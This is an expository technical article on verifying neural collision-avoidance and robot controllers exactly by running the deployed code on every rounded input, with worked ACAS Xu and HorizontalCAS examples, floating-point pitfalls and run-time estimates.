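# Exact verification of neural controllers by running the deployed code on every quantised input

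## Neural controllers, number formats and what it means to verify one

A neural controller is a neural network used to control a physical system while it operates. At each step, the network maps a few sensor readings to a score for each available action, and the surrounding software carries out the action with the best score. Verifying the controller means establishing that its output meets a stated requirement for every input it can receive. Most verification tools analyse the network's layers mathematically. For a controller with few inputs, a simpler option is to round each input to a finite grid and run the network on every grid point.

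The usual test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It takes the position and motion of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) relative to the aircraft it protects (the ownship) and once a second issues one of five horizontal advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn, "weak left" and "weak right" command a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" command a turn of 3 degrees per second. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list ACAS Xu among the competition's benchmarks, with 45 networks, ten properties and 186 problems.

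### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu did not start out as a neural network. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of reaching each next state. Dynamic programming then computes a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. All values start at zero, and the computer updates them over and over with the Bellman equation, which Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write as

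Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. R is the reward, T the transition probability, and γ a discount factor that makes the updates converge. The reward penalises near mid-air collisions, but also needless alerts and changes of direction. Once the values settle, the best action in a state is the one with the highest value.

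A computer can only do this for finitely many states, so the designers put a grid over the seven variables that describe an encounter. The grid has 120 million points, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). With five scores at each point, the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up over two gigabytes, even after the designers cut down an earlier table by a factor of 180. Certified avionics cannot hold that much. Julian and colleagues estimated that a representation under 120 MB would suit legacy hardware, and even a recent flight management computer has only 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

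Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Their first network, with about 600,000 parameters (2.4 MB), chose the same advisory as the table in 98 per cent of states, but evaluating it took fifty times as long as a table lookup. So they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five variables as inputs. Total storage stayed about the same, but only one small network has to run for each state.

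Each network in the public version has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. A hidden layer computes relu(Wx + b), where x is the previous layer's output, W and b are trained weights and biases, and relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The public networks reverse the sign of the scores, so the network's advisory is the one with the lowest score.

Julian and colleagues trained their large network with a loss that most heavily penalised errors that would change the preferred advisory, and it kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 small networks with ACAS Xu tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of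 states where it calls for a turn. Part of that gap may arise because the networks probably learned from a different version of the tables. The tables in the 2026 paper hold about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the 2018 table holds 120 million in all. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on turns, because clear of conflict fills most of the state space.

Outsiders cannot retrain the original networks. Jia and Rinard (2021) report in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that they asked for the training data. The developers replied that regulation prevented its release and pointed them to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS has the same seven variables and five advisories as ACAS Xu, but it fixes both aircraft speeds, so each of its 40 networks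 has three inputs. Together the networks take up 442 KB, compared with 40.6 MB for the table they replace, and they give the same advisory as that table 97.9 per cent of the time. The table below compares the two systems. Its operating ranges for ACAS Xu come from Bak and Tran (2022), *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

| Input | Meaning | ACAS Xu networks | HorizontalCAS networks |
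|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 0 to 50,000 ft, 32 grid values |
| θ | angle to intruder, from ownship's heading | −180° to 180° | −180° to 180°, 41 grid values |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to ownship's | −180° to 180° | −180° to 180°, 41 grid values |
| v_own | speed of ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 185 ft/s |
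| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | selects the network (9 values) | selects the network (8 values) |
| a_prev | previous advisory | selects the network (5 values) | selects the network (5 values) |

Results on "HorizontalCAS" are not always about the same networks. The published code differs a little from the 2019 paper. Christensen and colleagues, who retrained the system from that code, list distances up to 56,000 ft and a speed of 200 ft/s for both aircraft. Jia and Rinard changed the system further and let the two speeds vary again, so their networks have five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu.

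### Specifications, and two ways for a verifier to be wrong

Write f for the function from inputs to scores. A specification is a statement of the form

for all x, P(x) implies R(f(x))

where P is a condition on the input and R a condition on the output. Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, wrote ten of these for ACAS Xu, and the ninth gives the flavour. It applies to the network for τ = 5 seconds and a previous advisory of weak right. P requires the intruder to be 2,000 to 7,000 ft away, 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose and flying almost exactly the opposite way, with both aircraft at no more than 150 ft/s and the ownship at no less than 100. R requires the network to switch to strong left. The specification concerns one run of the network on one input. Whether the aircraft then miss each other is a further matter, since that depends on how they move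 and on every later advisory.

A specification may also be a poor description of what the controller should do. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties against the tables that the networks imitate, and four of the properties failed for at least one previous advisory. Katz and colleagues had verified these properties on only some of the 45 networks, so the failures do not contradict the earlier proofs, but they leave open whether the tables or the properties should be changed.

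A verifier takes a function and a specification and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if every function it reports as safe is safe, and complete if it reports every safe function as safe. Neither property implies the other, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete, and one that always returns "safe" is complete but not sound.

For an unsound verifier, take a network with one input x and the output

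y = 100·relu(x − 0.52) − 200·relu(x − 0.55) + 100·relu(x − 0.58)

and the specification that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. The output is zero almost everywhere, with a narrow spike that reaches 3 at x = 0.55. A tester that runs the network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 never meets the spike and reports "safe", which is false. Such a tester is complete all the same. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this holds for every search that reports "safe" when it has found no counterexample: if there are none, it will find none, provided that it runs the code that will actually be deployed.

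Incompleteness usually comes from loose bounds. Suppose two neurons both compute relu(x) and the output y is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, so "y is at most 0.5" is true for every x between 0 and 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron finds that both lie between 0 and 1, concludes that their difference lies between −1 and 1, and cannot prove the property. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network outputs, calls this a "don't know" state. In this example, cutting the input range in half and bounding each half separately is enough to prove the property, but on real networks the number of pieces can grow very large.

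A verifier is exact if it is both sound and complete, which is also how Jia and Rinard use the word. Exactness is relative to the function the verifier checked, and a neural network has at least two functions it could check, because computers do not calculate with real numbers.

### How computers store the numbers

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating point by default. Some accelerators use 16 or even 8 bits. A floating-point number is a signed significand (its leading digits) times a power of two. The 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. Since the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.0000001 just above 1, but 2 just above 16,777,216 (2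 to the power 24). The format cannot represent 16,777,217, so the processor has to round it.

That is enough to make addition depend on order. In 32-bit arithmetic with the usual rounding to the nearest number,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216, whereas

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Szász and colleagues show that the same thing happens in 64-bit arithmetic at 2 to the power 53, with the right rounding mode. Floating-point addition is not associative. Each neuron past the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network adds up 50 products and a bias, in an order that depends on the software library, the processor and how the work is split among parallel units. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they matter when two advisories have nearly equal scores.

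Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced instead. The computer stores an integer, and the programmer chooses the value of one unit. With a unit of 1/256, 0.73 is stored as the integer 187, which represents about 0.7305. Adding two such numbers is integer addition, so sums are the same in any order as long as nothing overflows the available bits. Products have more digits than fit and must be rounded, but the rounding error is bounded. Plain integers have a unit of 1, and an 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127. Networks that run on integers attach a scale factor to them, which makes them much like fixed-point numbers.

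The real-valued model is the network as a function over real numbers, with no rounding. The deployed function is what the inference code computes on its hardware, including every rounding step in the order it occurs. Most verifiers prove statements about the real-valued model, but the aircraft runs the deployed function, and a proof about one need not hold for the other.

### Two meanings of "quantised"

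In the literature a "quantised" network can be either of two quite different things. Input quantisation rounds each input to one of finitely many values before the network runs. For evenly spaced values Jia and Rinard use the formula

q(x) = round((x − b) / s) · s + b

with step s and offset b. The 41 bearing values of HorizontalCAS lie 9 degrees apart, so s is 9 and b can be 0. A measured bearing of 31 degrees gives 31/9 ≈ 3.44, which rounds to 3, and the network receives 27 degrees. The distance values are unevenly spaced, and there the rule is simply to take the nearest one. Nothing inside the network changes; Bak and Tran describe the rounding as a preprocessing layer that leaves the network's own floating-point values alone. The original table needed the same step, since a measured state hardly ever falls on a grid point and the system looked up the nearest one.

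Network quantisation stores the weights and intermediate values themselves in few bits to save memory and time. For example, if a designer stores a weight of 0.7312 as an 8-bit integer with a unit of 0.01, the stored integer is 73 and the weight becomes 0.73. An incoming value of 2 then contributes 1.46 to the sum instead of 1.4624. The network therefore computes a different function, even if the sensor reading is as fine as before.

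This difference matters a great deal for verification, as the network with the spike at 0.55 shows. If software rounds x to the nearest tenth before the network runs, only eleven inputs can reach the network. The eleven runs that were an unsound test of the original network are then an exact check of the rounded one. The weights still encode the spike, but no input reaches it. Storing the weights in 8 bits would not have this effect, because x could still be 0.55 and the eleven runs would not test that input.

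## Checking a controller by running it on every rounded input

The network with the spike at 0.55 took eleven runs to check once software rounded its input to tenths. Jia and Rinard made a general method out of this for networks with few inputs. They put a rounding function q in front of a trained network f. The controller that flies is then

f^q(x) = f(q(x))

and because q has only finitely many possible values, a computer can run f on all of them.

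In Christensen and colleagues' version of HorizontalCAS, which takes its ranges from the published code, each of the five inputs has its own grid. The two angles and the two speeds follow the rounding formula for evenly spaced values. The distance grid is finer close to the ownship. Its 32 values are 0, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400, 500, 510, 750, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 7,000 ft, then steps of 2,000 ft up to 21,000, and wider steps up to 56,000. For distances, q rounds x to the nearest grid value.

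Suppose the intruder is 4,380 ft away at a bearing of −14 degrees (negative bearings are to the right), with a relative heading of −179.9 degrees. The ownship flies at 130 ft/s and the intruder flies at 90 ft/s. The angle grids have steps of 9 degrees, and the speed grids contain 50, 100, 150 and 200 ft/s. After rounding, the network receives 4,000 ft, −18 degrees, −180 degrees, 150 ft/s and 100 ft/s.

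To check the specification "for all x, P(x) implies R(f^q(x))", Jia and Rinard define the set

S_p = { q(x) : P(x) }

which holds every rounded value that some reading satisfying P can produce. The check is a loop over this set:

```
for each s in S_p:
    if R(f(s)) is false:
        report "unsafe", with s as the counterexample
if no s failed:
    report "safe"
```

P is a condition on the reading before rounding, so S_p can contain points that do not satisfy P. If P is "x lies between 0.52 and 0.58" and q rounds to tenths, S_p consists of 0.5 and 0.6, which both lie outside the range. A program that selected points by testing P on each grid point would select none.

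When P gives a separate range for each input, as the ACAS Xu properties do, S_p is easy to compute. The program rounds both ends of each range, takes all the grid values from one result to the other, and forms every combination across the inputs. It takes more work when P ties inputs together, for instance by requiring that the two aircraft are on course to pass within 500 ft of each other, because the program then has to check for each grid point whether any reading that rounds to it satisfies P.

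A failing grid point is always a real failure, because at least one reading satisfies P and rounds to it, and every such reading fails. The loop can continue after the first failure and produce the complete list, which a designer can use for repairs. Christensen and colleagues did this with HorizontalCAS. They ran each of their 40 networks on all of its 53,792 grid points and compared the advisory with the table's. Wherever the two differed, they stored the table's answer in a small lookup table that overrides the network. The networks agreed with the table on 99.65 per cent of points on average, so they had to store answers for only about 7,500 of the 2.15 million points.

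The method needs only a program that runs the network. Jia and Rinard point out that it therefore extends to unusual architectures that other verifiers would need new mathematics to handle, such as networks that solve a differential equation instead of using a stack of layers. One pass over the whole grid is also enough to check any number of specifications, because the program can keep the outputs in memory and test each P and R in turn.

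### Choosing the grid and keeping it in the aircraft

The check works with any finite grid. Jia and Rinard also require that q(x) = x for every point x in the training table's grid, where the network learned its scores. f^q and f then agree on the whole table, so an existing network can be used without retraining, and its accuracy measured on the table also holds for the rounded controller. With a bearing step of 10 degrees instead of 9, a reading of 27 degrees would become 30, where the table has no entry to compare with the network's output. A finer grid that includes the table's points also meets the condition. Jia and Rinard suggest that it might improve accuracy, because the network then interpolates between those points, but it requires more runs.

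The deployed software also has to round its inputs. If a team verifies the network on rounded inputs but ships it without q, the aircraft runs f on raw readings, almost none of which the team has tested. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, keeping q added only about 2 per cent to the running time.

Accounts differ on how much rounding departs from the original tables. Jia and Rinard rely on simulations by Julian and colleagues in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advisories. Christensen and colleagues write that the original table-based systems interpolated between the surrounding grid points, and call their own rounding a deliberate deviation. How much rounding worsens control does not affect the check.

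Even the ordinary HorizontalCAS rounds one of its inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer's software rounds τ, which selects the network, down to the nearest available value. A reading of 9.9 seconds therefore selects the 5-second network, although 10 is much closer. A property of the 5-second network thus applies to every encounter with τ of at least 5 and less than 10 seconds.

### Why the verdict is exact, and what that depends on

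R(f(q(x))) holds for every x that satisfies P exactly when R(f(s)) holds for every s in S_p, because S_p contains the values q(x) for those x and nothing else. The loop tests R(f(s)) for each s in S_p. It uses no bounds or approximations, so it never has to return "unknown".

To get from there to a conclusion about an aircraft takes five premises:

1. The network can receive only finitely many inputs. Otherwise the loop never finishes, or somebody stops it early and a "safe" verdict is unsound. It is easy to get this wrong, because the formula for evenly spaced grids has no upper or lower limit. It rounds a speed of 1,190 ft/s to 1,200, although the speed grid ends at 200. The software has to clamp such a reading (replace it by the nearest end of the grid) or reject it. Christensen and colleagues propose range checks, and leave the surrounding system to deal with states outside the range.

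2. The loop covers S_p and nothing else. If the list lacks a point, the check can report "safe" for a controller that fails there, so it is unsound. If the list has a point too many, a failure at that point can condemn a safe controller, so the check is incomplete.

3. The code in the loop is the code that flies. Otherwise the verdict is exact for a program that no aircraft runs, and neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is certain to carry over. pyCASX, a Python package that runs collision avoidance networks of this kind, lets the user choose between three inference backends, and a sweep with one of them does not automatically cover the other two.

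4. The code is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If it is not, one run per input is only a sample and "safe" is unsound. A failure that has occurred is still a failure. Hidden memory, such as a running average of recent scores, has the same effect. The previous advisory does no harm, even though it is a kind of memory, because it selects the network and so counts as an input.

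5. The specification is the one that matters. If it is wrong, the verdict is still exact, but it does not support the conclusion that the controller is safe. Julian and Kochenderfer call the ten ACAS Xu properties "only sanity checks", which do not guarantee safety over time.

The second premise can fail because of a tiny rounding difference. In 64-bit arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004. If q computes 3 × 0.1 in flight and the loop runs the network at 0.3, the loop tests an input that the network never receives and misses the one that it does. The outputs will nearly always be the same, but exact verification is supposed to give a stronger guarantee than that. The simplest remedy is to generate the list with the deployed q. Alternatively, q can return a position in a stored list, and the loop can read its values from the same list.

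Jia and Rinard round distances with a lookup table, which can give different results from the rounding formula. All gaps between neighbouring grid distances are multiples of 5 ft, so they precompute the nearest grid value for each 5 ft interval and look it up at run time. But the midpoint between 0 and 25 ft is 12.5 ft, which falls inside the interval from 10 to 15 ft, and the code rounds every reading in that interval to the same value, whichever grid value is closer. The same happens around 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 ft. Moving the rounding threshold by 2.5 ft will not matter to a pilot, but it can change which inputs need checking. For a specification about distances under 12 ft, the formula gives S_p the single distance 0, while the code may also send 25 ft to the network. Computing S_p with the deployed q again gives the right list.

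The third premise covers more than the network. The measured state passes through a rounding step, usually some rescaling, then the network, and finally a step that turns five scores into one advisory. According to Christensen and colleagues, the system excludes some advisories depending on the previous one, so it does not always issue the advisory with the best score. The highest score is best in HorizontalCAS, whereas the lowest is best in the public ACAS Xu networks. Someone who copies a property from one to the other without reversing the comparison will require the right advisory to have the worst score. It is safer to put the whole path into the loop and state R about the final advisory.

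Jia and Rinard describe their results as immune to floating-point error. Floating-point errors still occur in the verification loop, but they are the same as those on the aircraft, provided that the code and its arithmetic match. Jia and Rinard ran the network on large batches of inputs because PyTorch, the library they used, is much faster that way, whereas a controller in flight handles one state per second. A team has to establish whether these two ways of running the network agree in every bit on its own software and hardware.

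### The experiment

Jia and Rinard trained two networks for τ = 5 seconds and a previous advisory of weak right, one of the 35 combinations of τ and previous advisory in their version of the system. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 10,800 parameters, and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 61,700 parameters. Each network's five inputs take 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 values, so the full grid has 860,672 points.

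They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that bounds and splits regions of inputs. They tested both methods on property 9, which many verifiers take longest to check. The other ACAS Xu properties suit the system less well. Property 1, for instance, requires an ownship speed of at least 1,145 ft/s. ReluVal ran on several processor cores and enumeration on one.

| | Small network | Large network |
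|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 neurons | 7 of 100 neurons |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 inputs | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Enumeration, 60 inputs for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

Jia and Rinard report a speed-up of tens of thousands of times. That is the ratio of 171.239 to 0.002 seconds, about 86,000, and it comes from running the large network on only 60 inputs. The same comparison gives about 300 for the small network. Neither ratio is precise, because the 0.002 seconds is rounded and is probably mostly the fixed overhead of calling the library. At the speed of the full sweep, 60 inputs would take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

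The full sweep was about 1.6 times as fast as ReluVal on the small network and 198 times as fast on the large one. In some ways this is the fairer comparison, because someone with many specifications to check would run the sweep once and reuse the outputs. The sweep times exclude testing P and R, which takes little time for properties like these.

The sweep took 2.3 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. For the sweep, a larger network only adds multiplications to each run. A verifier that bounds a whole region may also have to split it into many more pieces, because the bounds get looser with every layer. These timings cover only one property, two networks and one workstation, and there have been faster verifiers since.

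The two methods also verify different functions. ReluVal analyses f at every point of a continuous region, so its proof holds without rounding the sensor readings in flight. Enumeration checks f^q, which is much easier to verify, but its 0.384-second run is of no use to a designer who does not want to round the readings.

A proof about f also covers f^q if readings in the region always round to points in the region, because f^q then runs f only on inputs the proof covers. Readings near the edges may round to points outside the region, and then f can satisfy a property that f^q violates. f^q can also satisfy a property that f violates, when f is right at every point of S_p but wrong somewhere between those points.

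### Property 9, worked by hand

Property 9 is small enough that you can check the count of 60 by hand. The region P limits all five inputs. In the table below, the third column lists the grid values inside the region, and the fourth lists the values that readings in the region can round to. Jia and Rinard give the angles in radians, from −0.4 to −0.14 for the bearing and from −3.141592 to −3.131592 for the heading.

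| Input | Region P | Grid values inside P | Values in S_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2,000 to 7,000 ft | 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 7,000 | the same five |
| Bearing | −22.92° to −8.02° | −18°, −9° | −27°, −18°, −9° |
| Relative heading | just above −180° to −179.43° | −180°, if one ignores a tiny gap | −180° |
| Ownship speed | 100 to 150 ft/s | 100, 150 | the same two |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 150 ft/s | 50, 100, 150 | the same three with a clamp; also 0 without |

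Jia and Rinard's 60 states match the third column (5 · 2 · 1 · 2 · 3 = 60). Their definition of S_p corresponds to the fourth column, where the bearing has one more value, −27 degrees. The halfway point between −18 and −27 degrees is −22.5. Readings from there to −22.92 degrees satisfy P but round to −27, which is outside the region. If the software clamps speeds to the table, the set therefore has 5 · 3 · 1 · 2 · 3 = 90 states, 30 of which come from this range of bearings less than half a degree wide.

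Those 30 states can change the result of the check. Property 9 requires strong left for an intruder at −22.7 degrees. The controller rounds that angle to −27 degrees, so the network must output strong left at −27. The training table may well contain a different advisory there, since nobody designed it to satisfy this property, and a network that copied the table faithfully would then fail. This would be a real failure, because an aircraft with this controller would get the wrong advisory (by the standard of property 9) at −22.7 degrees, and a check of only the 60 states would miss it.

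The designer can use a finer bearing grid, so that rounding changes the readings less, or whoever owns the specification can end the region at −22.5 degrees, where the rounding switches. The second option needs no change to the grid and is reasonable if nobody had a particular reason for choosing −0.4 radians, but it does change the requirement.

A program that selects the grid points satisfying P can report "safe" without ever running the network. The region's heading range starts at −3.141592 radians, and the grid point is −π, or −3.14159265…, which is lower by less than a millionth of a radian. Read literally, P therefore excludes every grid point, so the program would have nothing to run and would find no failure. Jia and Rinard evidently counted −π as inside, since they arrived at 60. Rounding the ends of the range avoids the problem because it gives −π.

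There is also a gap on the other side of −180 degrees. The grid contains both −180 and 180 degrees, which are the same direction but different inputs to the network. An intruder's relative heading of 179.9 degrees is only 0.2 degrees from −179.9, but it rounds to 180, where property 9 does not constrain the network. This gap exists because the specification is too narrow, not because the enumeration is wrong.

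A missing clamp would affect the intruder's speed. P allows speeds from 0, while the table starts at 50 ft/s. The formula Jia and Rinard print rounds any speed below 25 ft/s to 0, which adds a fourth value and increases S_p to 5 · 3 · 1 · 2 · 4 = 120 states. The network was not trained on an intruder speed of 0, and the grid of 860,672 points doesn't include it, so even the full sweep would miss 30 of the 120 states. A clamp would remove those 30 states, and the network would treat an almost stationary intruder as one flying at 50 ft/s. The code behind the experiment may well have a clamp that the printed formula lacks.

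None of this affects the timings, because 120 runs take hardly longer than 60. It could affect a verdict, but Jia and Rinard do not report whether either network satisfied property 9. They also state the property with strong left as the required advisory, as Katz and colleagues originally did, but then write that the network must give "weak right" on all 60 states checked. Weak right is the previous advisory and a turn towards the intruder. This is probably a slip in the text. If the code had the same error, the loop would still be exact, but it would reject a network that satisfies property 9.

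## How many inputs can be enumerated

Jia and Rinard's full sweep took less than half a second, but a few more inputs would have changed that. If a controller has d inputs and input i can take kᵢ values, the number of runs is

N = k₁ · k₂ · … · k_d

and one processor core needs N · c seconds, where c is the time for a single run. A sixth input with 41 values would make the sweep 41 times as long. Halving the step on all five inputs would make it about 32 times as long.

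An input with b bits has 2^b values, so the number of runs depends only on the total number of input bits. Ten 4-bit inputs need as many runs as five 8-bit inputs, and every extra bit doubles the time, whichever input it is added to.

The network, whatever its architecture, affects only c. That is why Jia and Rinard's sweep slowed down so little on their larger network.

### Counting inputs and counting regions

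Exact methods that analyse the real-valued model have to count regions of the input space instead of individual inputs. A relu network divides its input space into regions within which every neuron is either always on or always off, so the network is linear in each region. A verifier can check each region separately. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard upper bound, which is at most on the order of n^(h·d) regions for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons.

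The number of inputs is in the exponent here too, so adding inputs also makes verification harder with this method. The base is the number of grid values per input for enumeration and n^h for the regions. For Jia and Rinard's small network the bound is 50²⁵, or about 10⁴², and for the large one it is 100³⁵, or 10⁷⁰, while the grid has 860,672 points for both. Trained networks have far fewer regions than the bound allows, and a verifier needs only those that overlap P, but the bound shows how quickly extra neurons can make the problem harder.

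Froese and colleagues also prove that verifying the real-valued model is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. No known method is therefore fast in every case. If that input is rounded to k values, enumeration needs only k runs, however many layers the network has.

Current verifiers do far better than the worst case on ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists run times mostly between 1.5 and 60 seconds per problem, and the fastest tools usually take no more than three seconds. One core can run Jia and Rinard's small network about 7 million times in three seconds, so enumeration is faster if S_p has fewer points than that, although it checks the rounded controller, not the original.

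A large region P can be hard for a verifier even if the network is small. Property 7 of ACAS Xu covers the entire operating range of its network. Jia and Rinard cite a 2020 verifier that handled each case of properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes but needed 1.7 hours for property 7. Enumeration never has to check more than the full grid, however large P is. The 2018 ACAS Xu table has about 2.7 million points for each of the 45 networks, which one core could run through in a second or two.

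### Run times on one core and on one GPU

The small network ran 860,672 times in 0.384 seconds, or about 2.2 million runs per second. Jia and Rinard did no performance engineering and point out that more cores or a GPU would be faster.

*Fully-fused Multi-Layer Perceptrons on Intel Data Center GPUs* (Yuan, Bauinger and colleagues, 2024) describes code that keeps a small network's intermediate values in the fastest memory on the chip instead of writing them out after every layer. The benchmark network has 11 hidden layers of 64 neurons, making it over four times as large as Jia and Rinard's small network. With this code, an Intel Max 1550 GPU ran the network on 1,000 batches of 131,072 inputs in 0.083 seconds, or about 1.6 billion runs per second. On an Nvidia H100, similar code by other developers reached about 560 million runs per second, and ordinary PyTorch about 85 million.

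These times do not include generating the grid points or testing R on the outputs. The Intel code multiplies 16-bit numbers, so a sweep with it is exact only for a controller that uses the same arithmetic. The rate is best read as an estimate of what one GPU can do with carefully written code.

| Inputs | Runs | One core, 2.2 million runs/s | One GPU, 1.6 billion runs/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS grid, one network | 860,672 | 0.4 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
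| One 32-bit number | 2³² | 32 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Five 8-bit inputs | 2⁴⁰ | 5.7 days | 12 minutes |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2⁶⁴ | 260,000 years | 370 years |
| Three 32-bit numbers | 2⁹⁶ | about 10¹⁵ years | over 10¹² years |

In one day, a CPU core can run the code on every value of an input about 37 bits long, and a GPU can do the same for about 47 bits. A thousand GPUs running for a year could cover about 65 bits. Making the hardware a thousand times faster adds only about ten bits.

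ACAS Xu is well within these limits if its inputs are rounded to the values in its tables. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used have about 450 million states, which one core could run in a little over three minutes. Without rounding, five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Restricting the inputs to their operating ranges hardly helps, because floating-point numbers are densest near zero. About half of all positive 32-bit floats lie between 0 and 1, and limiting the distance to 60,760 ft excludes only 44 per cent of the positive values. Rounding the distance to whole feet leaves 60,761 values, which fit in 16 bits.

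### Where people already test every 32-bit number

Testing every value of one 32-bit input is manageable, and it is routine in some areas. Manino and colleagues did it to build NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems for testing tools that verify C code. They needed the right answer to each problem to score a tool, and they found the answers for 58 properties of mathematical functions and 57 properties of activation functions (the functions, such as ReLU, that a network applies to each neuron's sum) by testing every 32-bit input.

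They also trained 16 networks with one input to imitate a polynomial between −2 and 3, and ran each network on every 32-bit number in that range, about 2.1 billion values, to find the input where it was furthest from the polynomial. They then took an interval 0.1 wide around that input, computed the network's largest error in it against a straight-line approximation of the polynomial, and wrote six specifications for each network. Three are false because they set a limit below the largest error, and the other three are true because they set a limit above it.

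The 115 properties of the functions come from textbook mathematics, but 29 of them are false for the code. For example, SoftSign, which computes x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at the third representable number above 15. A program can check whether a function ever decreases with about 2³² comparisons, instead of testing all of the roughly 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, because a function that decreases anywhere must decrease between two neighbouring numbers.

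Developers of mathematical libraries use the same approach. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 libraries. For functions of one 32-bit number, they ran the code on all 2³² − 2²⁴ finite values and compared each result with a more precise calculation. For cosine, the largest error was 0.5 units in the last digit in LLVM's library, the smallest possible, and 2.91 units in Newlib.

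Functions of two numbers can have too many inputs to test them all. The power function x^y has about 2⁶¹ pairs of positive 32-bit inputs whose result is neither too large nor too small to represent, and Gladman and colleagues write that an exhaustive search is not possible "with academic resources". Their program instead splits the inputs into ranges, tries a large random sample in each, keeps the ranges with the largest errors and splits those again. This finds large errors but cannot rule out larger ones. The same goes for functions of one 64-bit number.

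The CORE-MATH library, by Sibidanov, Zimmermann and Glondu, also separates functions of one 32-bit number from functions with more possible inputs. According to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), its functions of one 32-bit number always return the correctly rounded result, meaning the representable number that the rounding rule picks for the true value. Its 64-bit functions and its 32-bit functions of two numbers return the correct result unless they meet a harder case than any the developers knew of, in which case they print an error message.

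The RLIBM project uses enumeration to construct the code as well as to check it. For every 32-bit input, its software computes the range of 64-bit results that would round to the right answer, then looks for a polynomial that stays within all of these ranges. *RLIBM-32* (2021) covers ten functions this way, and the 32-bit GNU and Intel libraries it was compared with gave some wrong results. Many inputs lead to the same intermediate value, so for two of the trigonometric functions, the polynomials have to be right at only about 120 million points.

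The result of testing every input holds only for the settings used in the test, such as the rounding mode. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent, which uses CORE-MATH code, is correct for every input when the processor rounds to the nearest number. Gladman and colleagues found that when the processor rounds towards zero, the function returns exactly 1 for an input near 9.01 instead of the next number below 1. *Correctly Rounded Math Libraries without Worrying about the Application's Rounding Mode* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) addresses this problem with a version of RLIBM that gives correct results for all inputs of up to 32 bits in all four standard rounding modes.

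### Robot controllers with low-bit inputs

Robot controllers usually have more inputs than ACAS Xu, so enumeration is feasible only if each input has just a few bits. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained controllers for five simulated robots with as few bits as they could without losing performance. Their software rounds every input to one of 2^b levels and sets out-of-range readings to the nearest limit, so the set of possible inputs is finite. The table below uses their choice of b, the number of inputs in the standard version of each task, and the same GPU rate as before.

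| Robot | Inputs | Bits per input | Runs | One GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs, moves in a plane) | 17 | 3 | 2⁵¹ | 17 days |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 6 | 2⁶⁶ | 1,500 years |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 3 | 2⁸¹ | 50 million years |
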